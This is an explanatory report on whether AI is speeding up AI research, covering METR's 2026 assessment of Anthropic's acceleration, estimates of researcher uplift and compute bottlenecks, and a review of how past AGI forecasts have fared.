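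Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds, based on judgment rather than measurement, that each loop could keep progress accelerating by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production is the slowest loop but gets the best odds, perhaps because a company can build a second factory without new ideas, whereas software progress always needs them. If these odds are roughly right, a shortage of compute that stopped a software explosion would more likely delay rapid progress by some years than rule it out.

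The money loop is already running, since AI companies earn more as their models improve and buy new chips with this income and with investment made in the hope of more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. Politics could interrupt this growth. They report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

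### How close current systems are

Cunningham and colleagues also examined whether the software loop was already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and asked how much each additional point increases the productivity of AI research.

By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They also assume that research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling every year, so that doubling the effort doubles the efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore roughly double research effort, which would produce the next doubling of efficiency. Each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

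To see how near AI was to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues started from February 2025, when AI did not clearly make programmers more productive. Anthropic's best models had since gained 16 points, and staff in a company survey reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, but the true figure is probably lower, because the researchers think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research about ten times as productive over the same period.

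The conclusion that AI was still below the threshold depends on how fast software has been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates. Here is the threshold for three of them, with their other assumptions unchanged:

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 14% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the fastest estimate, the 9% would already be above the threshold.

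The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Suppose AI made staff 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points and raised this to 4 times over the last six. The recent gain would then be about 18% a point, above even the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain from each point has probably been rising. Their estimate also dates from September, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Their calculation is most useful for showing which numbers matter, since the uncertainty in those numbers could easily reverse the answer.

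### Measurements that would settle the question

Companies could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing figures they already have or could collect. The most valuable figure may be how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of about ten.

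A company could test whether compute is a bottleneck by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and compute and comparing their results. This would be expensive with human researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would hardly help but doubling both would help a lot, labour and compute are probably complements.

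A randomised trial could also show how much each new model adds to research. Half the teams would get the new model immediately, and the other half would keep the old one for a few weeks. This would replace staff guesses about their own productivity with a direct comparison, though a few weeks may be too short to tell whether the new model led to better research directions.

Ord wants companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for reinforcement learning. If these times fell from months to weeks while each round brought as much improvement as before, the loop would be speeding up. If they stopped falling, growth might still be very fast, but without what Ord considers the main source of the most explosive growth.

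METR's time horizon is less suitable for this purpose because it could rise to infinity if AI stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even if AI still lacked abilities that the test doesn't cover. Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can't prove or rule out an explosion, because the returns to research may change later. When an estimate is as close to the threshold as Tadepalli's 1.07, a small error could put it on the wrong side.

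Outsiders can't make most of these measurements. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report them, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running such systems.

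## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of these internal figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded, the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain, and wrote that it would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

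Uplift is how much more productive AI makes a worker, and acceleration is how much faster the models improve. If AI made workers four times as productive, an uplift of 4, the models would improve less than four times as fast, because experiments also take time.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The assessment ran from mid-August to the end of October and occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team saw scores for unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to those models.

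Anthropic could refuse requests and remove non-public information before publication. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Outsiders can therefore examine the trend in benchmark scores, but not METR's main reasons for attributing the speedup to AI or its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

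The hidden evidence may not settle the question either. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy on scaling, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

### A steeper trend in test scores

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, the scores of successive models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it.

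The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions of the analysis fitted the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers brought the estimate down to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives two reasons the main estimate could be too high. Recent models may fit the tests too closely, and Anthropic progressed slowly before late 2025 compared with other companies, which makes its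 later pace look more impressive.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. The newer, unreleased models make that reading hard to maintain, because they continue to improve quickly after the jump. Adding them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

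Still, the trend may include both a jump and a faster pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, and found that this fitted quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump raises capability once, while a steeper line adds more every month.

### Was AI the cause?

Anthropic's compute was already growing every year before October 2025, so compute could explain the acceleration only if the company's training compute had started growing faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, which had Anthropic's internal data on this, was confident that faster growth was not the explanation.

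METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration that remained in October 2026. By that guess, if the pace had doubled, Anthropic's models would have been improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR called the guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

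One rival explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt a method that had already sped up OpenAI's progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. It trained these models by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. AI agents were too weak at the time to be a plausible cause of the change. Anthropic's scores showed a similar break about a year later. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both breaks, each company sped up once, and METR's doubling is only weak evidence of a feedback loop.

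This fits the timing well and is compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's belief that AI was the main reason for the fast pace a year later, and the material Anthropic removed includes METR's evidence for that belief. A second break in OpenAI's trend would be better evidence for the loop if no new training method explained it.

Tadepalli, whose model of partial automation separated capability from efficiency, raises a different objection. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but researchers also use compute for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that when researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test, their company has a strong incentive to give them more computers. Counting that extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

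Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute both double, the pace also doubles, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain, based on the exponents. Removing that share of METR's 80% leaves 44% for AI labour.

How to divide the credit between AI and added compute is partly a matter of definition. If Anthropic added the compute only because AI had made it worth having, then without AI it would have lost the speedup from both. But the division matters when judging whether a software-only explosion is possible, because in that scenario the stock of computers is fixed. If an acceleration needed more research compute, it shows that AI and added compute can speed up research together, which is weaker evidence that AI could do it alone.

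### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out in July what this might mean for research. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as thinking, planning experiments and reading results, and that AI helps only with the code. In a standard economic model, the value of their work is then:

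research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Kwa found that the answer hardly changes if code and other work are somewhat better or worse substitutes for each other. If other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers would not have written eight times as much code. Even if coding took no time, they could only double their other work, and would need only twice as much code to go with it.

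But lines of code may be a poor measure of useful work. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. A reviewer of Kwa's draft suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that half of it might have very little value.

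Even after these corrections, researcher uplift is still higher than acceleration because research also needs compute. Here are Kwa's calculation and two corrected versions, with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 used to convert uplift into pace while compute stays the same:

| Assumption about the new code | Useful code | Researcher uplift | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| As useful per line as the old code | 8-fold | 2.8 | 1.8 |
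| 1.83 times as long for the same function | 4.4-fold | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 times as long, and half has little value | 2.7-fold | 1.6 | 1.3 |

So an eightfold increase in code might speed up research by 30% to 80%. Kwa thought an uplift of about 2.5 was most likely, though some colleagues thought he had concluded too much from one measurement. The true figure could also be higher, because the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. For comparison, *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before the announcement of Mythos, put the speedup of research engineering at about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 a few months later at OpenAI and Anthropic.

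### Why people misjudge their own uplift

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers could use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually made them about 20% slower.

That slowdown is out of date. The models were much weaker then, and part of the problem was that the developers had little experience with the tools. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a longer replication, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) includes newer data that suggest AI helps more than it did in the original trial. Even though AI has improved, the gap between what people felt and what METR measured is still a reason to doubt other companies' surveys.

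Self-reports can overstate AI's benefit even when people time themselves accurately, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose AI lets a researcher make an elaborate chart in one hour that would have taken two working days by hand. That looks like a sixteenfold speedup, but the researcher would never have spent two days on the chart without AI. The more such tasks people take on, the more their estimates exaggerate the value of their work.

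In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that this judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence that had appeared since.

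The later survey in which staff said AI made them four times as productive suggested the opposite problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for not publishing the question or saying how long people had spent answering it. By October the number had risen again. In informal Slack polls, employees voting with emoji said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR gave these polls little weight.

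### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic also estimates that the share of its research work Claude did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In its August risk report, the company stated that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8% (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

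The supervision figure has only two data points, so forecasts based on it depend on the curve chosen. A straight line reaches 90% in September 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which is how technologies usually spread, reaches 90% around the end of 2026. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The share also depends on what Anthropic counts as research work. If AI takes over the easiest quarter of the work first, the rest may take much longer to automate.

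The public version of the August report described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR read a more detailed private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

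The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI's contribution rather than from more compute or other inputs. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

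At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10 the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and expressly not what it had observed from current ones. Because the policy covers expected as well as observed progress, Anthropic could accept that the threshold applied without accepting that AI had already doubled its pace of progress.

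### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Cotra argues that software has to improve two to three times as fast for the overall rate of AI progress to double. Models improve through more training compute as well as better software, and AI was speeding up only the software. If each used to contribute half of the progress, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total.

If labour and compute for experiments matter equally to software progress, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup in software, which gives an uplift of four to nine. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. At the faster pace, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help them more and more to keep the pace constant. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary uplift is about 10. An uplift of 10 is like giving every researcher ten days for each day that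 passes outside the company, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers.

An uplift of 10 roughly agrees with the Slack polls, but the polls are weak evidence, and the result depends heavily on the starting figure. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as in METR's estimate with all developers included, software progress has to be 1.8 times as fast, and the uplift before the last adjustment is only about 3. An uplift of 10 is also hard to reconcile with Kwa's model, in which it would require 100 times as much code if AI helped only with code. Anthropic's best internal models in October may well have helped with much more than that. AI may also have caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

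According to Cotra, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If Anthropic's pace instead stays at twice the old rate, the next three years will bring six years of progress at the old rate. If it doubles again in both the second and third years, they will bring fourteen. METR's main estimate compares one average rate with another, and the scores so far don't make clear whether the newer part of the trend is a straight line or the beginning of a curve.

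Christiano takes the possibility very seriously, but in the same month he gave it only a 1 in 3 chance if nobody slows down.

METR found no bottlenecks that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. This gives some support to these forecasts, but a bottleneck might not become visible until it slows research, and Anthropic removed the analysis that would let others judge how thoroughly METR had looked.

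In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the assessment leads him to expect full automation of AI research much sooner, since AI is already better at it than he had realised and is improving faster. But he is only moderately more confident in an intelligence explosion, in which progress would keep accelerating after that. This requires a feedback loop in which more capable AI provides more research labour, the labour increases total research effort even if compute is scarce, and the effort produces more capable AI.

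The evidence strengthens the first link most. On the second, Davidson thinks a doubled pace of progress rules out the most severe compute bottlenecks, though a compute shortage could still appear later. If Tadepalli is right that research compute grew along with labour, those bottlenecks are harder to rule out. Davidson also argues that if AI contributed little to the speedup, each unit of research effort must have produced more than people thought, which would strengthen the last link. This argument is weaker for a one-off gain from a new training method, because the next doubling of effort may not uncover another.

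Mowshowitz agrees that the situation is alarming, but thinks the assessment should have surprised people less than it did. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and staff at the leading companies had been warning publicly about short timelines for some time. Mowshowitz changed his own expectations only slightly, but Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz also says the fast path could fail if the estimates are wrong, bottlenecks appear, the results matter less than expected, or the companies stop.

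More fundamentally, faster progress on well-specified tasks may not mean faster progress in general. News reports tended to omit this qualification. AP (2026), for example, summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year before. The index consists of tasks with gradable answers, which are also the tasks on which reinforcement learning improves models most. Later in November, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models showed poor judgment, which gives reason to doubt that the gains carry over to open-ended research.

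According to EconoTimes, METR found that Anthropic's AI systems had not yet carried out any major, high-impact part of model training by themselves, though staff told METR about early signs of more independent work. For now, AI mostly helps people test their ideas. If people still have to decide which experiments to run, running ten times as many will produce much less than ten times the progress, and people may soon run short of ideas worth testing. But AI research includes an unusually large amount of work that a computer can grade, so Anthropic's models could keep speeding it up for some time before their poor judgment became the main limit.

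## How well have AGI forecasts done?

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and within two weeks several forecasters had moved their dates for very advanced AI forward by a year or more. People have been predicting such dates since the 1950s. Nobody can fully score a forecast of AGI until AGI exists, but many of the predicted dates have passed without it. Forecasters have also made smaller predictions that are easy to check, about things like test scores and company revenues.

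### Twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI dating back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Predictions that had already failed looked much like the ones people were still making.

Forecasters who were tracking real progress should have predicted a shorter wait for AGI in 1990 than in 1960. The predicted wait stayed at about twenty years, which suggests that they were choosing dates near enough to interest an audience but too far off for anyone to check soon. A forecaster could still have good reasons to predict twenty years, but we can learn little from the number alone.

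The paper is better known for finding that experts' dates looked the same as everyone else's. A news item, BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, still cites research from 2012 for the claim that experts predict AI no better than the public. But Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced Armstrong and Sotala's finding to a spreadsheet error. Their data didn't record who was an expert, and the column they had used to identify experts described how each person arrived at a prediction. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake. The clustering result still holds, but the study can't show whether expertise improves predictions.

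### Surveys of AI researchers

Armstrong and Sotala's collection included only people who had chosen to make a public prediction, but surveys can reach people who haven't. The median expert surveyed in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) gave AI a 50% chance of reaching a high level around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys on this question, asking researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that researchers gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2059 in the 2022 survey. Later analysis changed the 2022 date to 2060. ChatGPT came out a few months after the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and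 colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

Grace and colleagues also asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, and the answer was 2116. Jobs are made up of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should also beat them at every job. Yet changing the wording moved the date by 69 years, more than five times as much as the arrival of ChatGPT did.

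*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, attributes the difference to economic deployment, which takes longer than building the technology. But the question was when machines *could* do every job better and more cheaply, not when employers would use them. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have pictured jobs that people will always want a human to do, such as being a priest, or may not have thought carefully about the question. Either way, we can't treat 2047 as the field's considered opinion.

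The published date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must then fit a curve to each researcher's answers and merge the curves, and that both steps require judgment. An average of the answers to the two questions would reach 50% somewhere between 2047 and 2116.

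The surveys' predictions about smaller milestones have a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged the researchers about right overall. The predictions in the 2022 survey did worse. Researchers thought AI was years away from writing a high school history essay, but it could do so within months. They also expected that AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers in the next survey changed this estimate to 2025, although AI could arguably already do it at the time of that survey.

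AI Impacts ran the newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in 2024. It contains one of the largest errors on record. The median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

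### A brain's worth of computing

Ajeya Cotra tried to calculate a date, rather than ask for opinions, in a 2020 draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and then when somebody would be able to afford it.

Cotra's low estimate treats training an AI as similar to a person growing up. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to become a skilled adult, the total is about 10²⁴ operations. Her high estimate counts the operations performed by all our ancestors' nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴¹. Other comparisons, based on the size of the genome and on how long a brain-sized network might need to train, fall in between.

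The two extremes differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, or about 56 doublings. Getting from one to the other would take 17 years if affordable computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, grew tenfold every year, and about 70 years if it doubled every 15 months. Cotra used her own judgment to weight each comparison and arrived at a median of about 2050, which depends heavily on those weights.

GPT-4's training used about 20 times the low estimate and didn't produce a transformative AI. This is only weak evidence against Cotra's forecast, because she expected the raw figure to be too low and gave it little weight. Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach, arguing that we can't use the amount of computing that evolution or a child uses to work out how much a very different design would need. Earlier predictions based on this kind of comparison had also failed. In 1988, for example, Hans Moravec predicted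 that a supercomputer would match the human brain by about 2010.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040. Her calculation is still useful for showing which assumptions a date depends on, but those assumptions are uncertain enough to allow almost any date this century.

### Metaculus and the superforecasters

Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of hundreds of people, has a question about AGI with nearly 2,000 responses. In 2020, the median forecast was 50 years away. 80,000 Hours reports that by February 2026, forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Over the previous year, while AI was improving quickly, both dates had moved two years later.

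To count as AGI on Metaculus, a single system must pass a long conversation test, assemble a model car from instructions, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems. 80,000 Hours says this definition is both too strict and too loose. A system that could do all office work might fail because it couldn't assemble the car, while another might pass without being able to run a long project or come up with a new scientific idea.

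Metaculus has a good record on politics and economics. Open Philanthropy reports that the site's AI forecasts were better than chance but less accurate than its forecasts overall, and that its forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. These forecasters may also be unusually enthusiastic about AI, since they choose which questions to answer.

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, such as elections and wars. In a 2022 tournament, 33 of them gave only a 25% chance that AGI, as Metaculus defines it, would arrive by 2048. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known. It found that participants had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had underestimated it the most, despite their record in other areas.

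### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Todd compared forecasts made since early 2025 with what had happened by October 2026. He covered superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, the heads of AI companies and himself. His own formal forecasts came from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that he joined in August 2025. These are some of the comparisons:

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
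|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
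| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Almost everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts were closer but still underestimated the pace. Company leaders were usually too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. What they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen, which could still be three times as long as promised. If the same ratio applied to their forecasts of AGI in two to five years, AGI could take up to fifteen years.

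Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a gain of two points, when he should have treated it as a doubling, comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%.

Todd's results have several weaknesses. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he chose which forecasts to include. He also scored some of them before they were due. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too slow by October, if AI has already passed it, but it can't be proved too fast until the year is over. This biases an early count towards underestimates, though it can't explain a gap as large as the one on FrontierMath. The errors also aren't independent, because a single fast trend caused most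 of them.

The time horizon result also depends on who measured it. Huxiu put GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon at 70 minutes, months after AI had supposedly reached three hours.

Some forecasts were quite accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and AI scored 72.6%. Forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and 7 points too high on a test of fixing software bugs. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or the economy.

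### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecast revisions and the reasons for them. The first change came while the team was still writing *AI 2027*, when Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten, they left the scenario in 2027 because that was still his most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change".

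In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. A major reason was that the team now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The dates then moved earlier again. These are the medians for an Automated Coder:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
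| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Two changed estimates are enough to explain roughly all of Kokotajlo's April revision. He and his colleagues had been using a doubling time of 5.5 months for METR's time horizon, and he cut this to 4. At a constant rate, that shortens any wait by 27%, which would bring late 2029 forward to autumn 2028. He had also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, which takes off about another six months. Both changes had some evidence to support them, including new METR results and the rapid growth of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code.

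In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how far each measure had moved with how far the team's scenario predicted it would move by then. In February they found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July more data had raised the estimate to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on the bug-fixing test were far behind. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%.

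*AI 2027* places the full automation of coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 28 months, until August 2027. At 65% it would take 32 months, until December 2027, and at 60% it would take 35 months, until March 2028.

The percentage depends on how the measures are combined. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the February figure rose from about 65% to between 75% and 84%. The result for time horizons was also affected by an error in a published graph. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown by the mistaken curve, but 104% of the pace shown by a corrected curve.

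Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in August because the team's three extrapolation methods agreed, and the 75% pace roughly matched them too. However, he had chosen the inputs himself, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed. Lifland and Halstead both moved their dates later than the model's to allow for mistakes in it, but a large mistake found in November had made the model's dates too late.

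### The move to 2027

Lifland and colleagues used the doubled pace that METR had found at Anthropic, and its guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74). This put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In the earlier gradings, AI's effect on research had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario.

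The team then forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November the whole team thought it would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no major deliberate slowdown. They used several methods:

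| What the method extends | Forecast | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI's research taste, or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 | Taste is hard to measure |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate |
| The share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | late 2027 | The easiest work may go first |
| The growing productivity gain from each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 | The date depends on when AI's help is assumed to have begun |
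| The AI Futures Model, adjusted to match METR's result | February 2027 | Very few of its simulations match |

The first four methods leave out any further speedup from AI doing more of the research, so they underestimate the pace of progress if that feedback is strong. The team also used a simple model by Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence within about a year. But the model assumes that a software explosion happens, which is one of the main things in dispute.

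The adjusted model gives the earliest date. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations, each with different values for its unknown parameters. The team kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and looked at when a superhuman researcher arrived in them. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the simulations they had kept.

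Of the three authors, Kokotajlo had the most aggressive inputs, but even with these, fewer than 4% of simulations had reached a speedup of 1.7 by November. The February date therefore comes from a small and unusual part of the original forecast.

A result this unlikely under a model should also reduce trust in the model. Suppose someone was 90% confident that the model was sound, and thought a speedup this large had a 30% chance if the model was unsound. If the speedup had a 4% chance under the model, their confidence in the model should fall to about 55%. They should also consider that METR's estimate might be too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in their model but reached no strong conclusion, so it isn't clear that selecting its best-fitting simulations fixes the problem.

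A forecaster who gives 25 events a 4% chance each should expect about one of them to happen, so a single 4% surprise doesn't prove that the model is bad. Other forecasters had also considered rapid acceleration unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters an 8% chance, that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024.

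### Were people updating too quickly?

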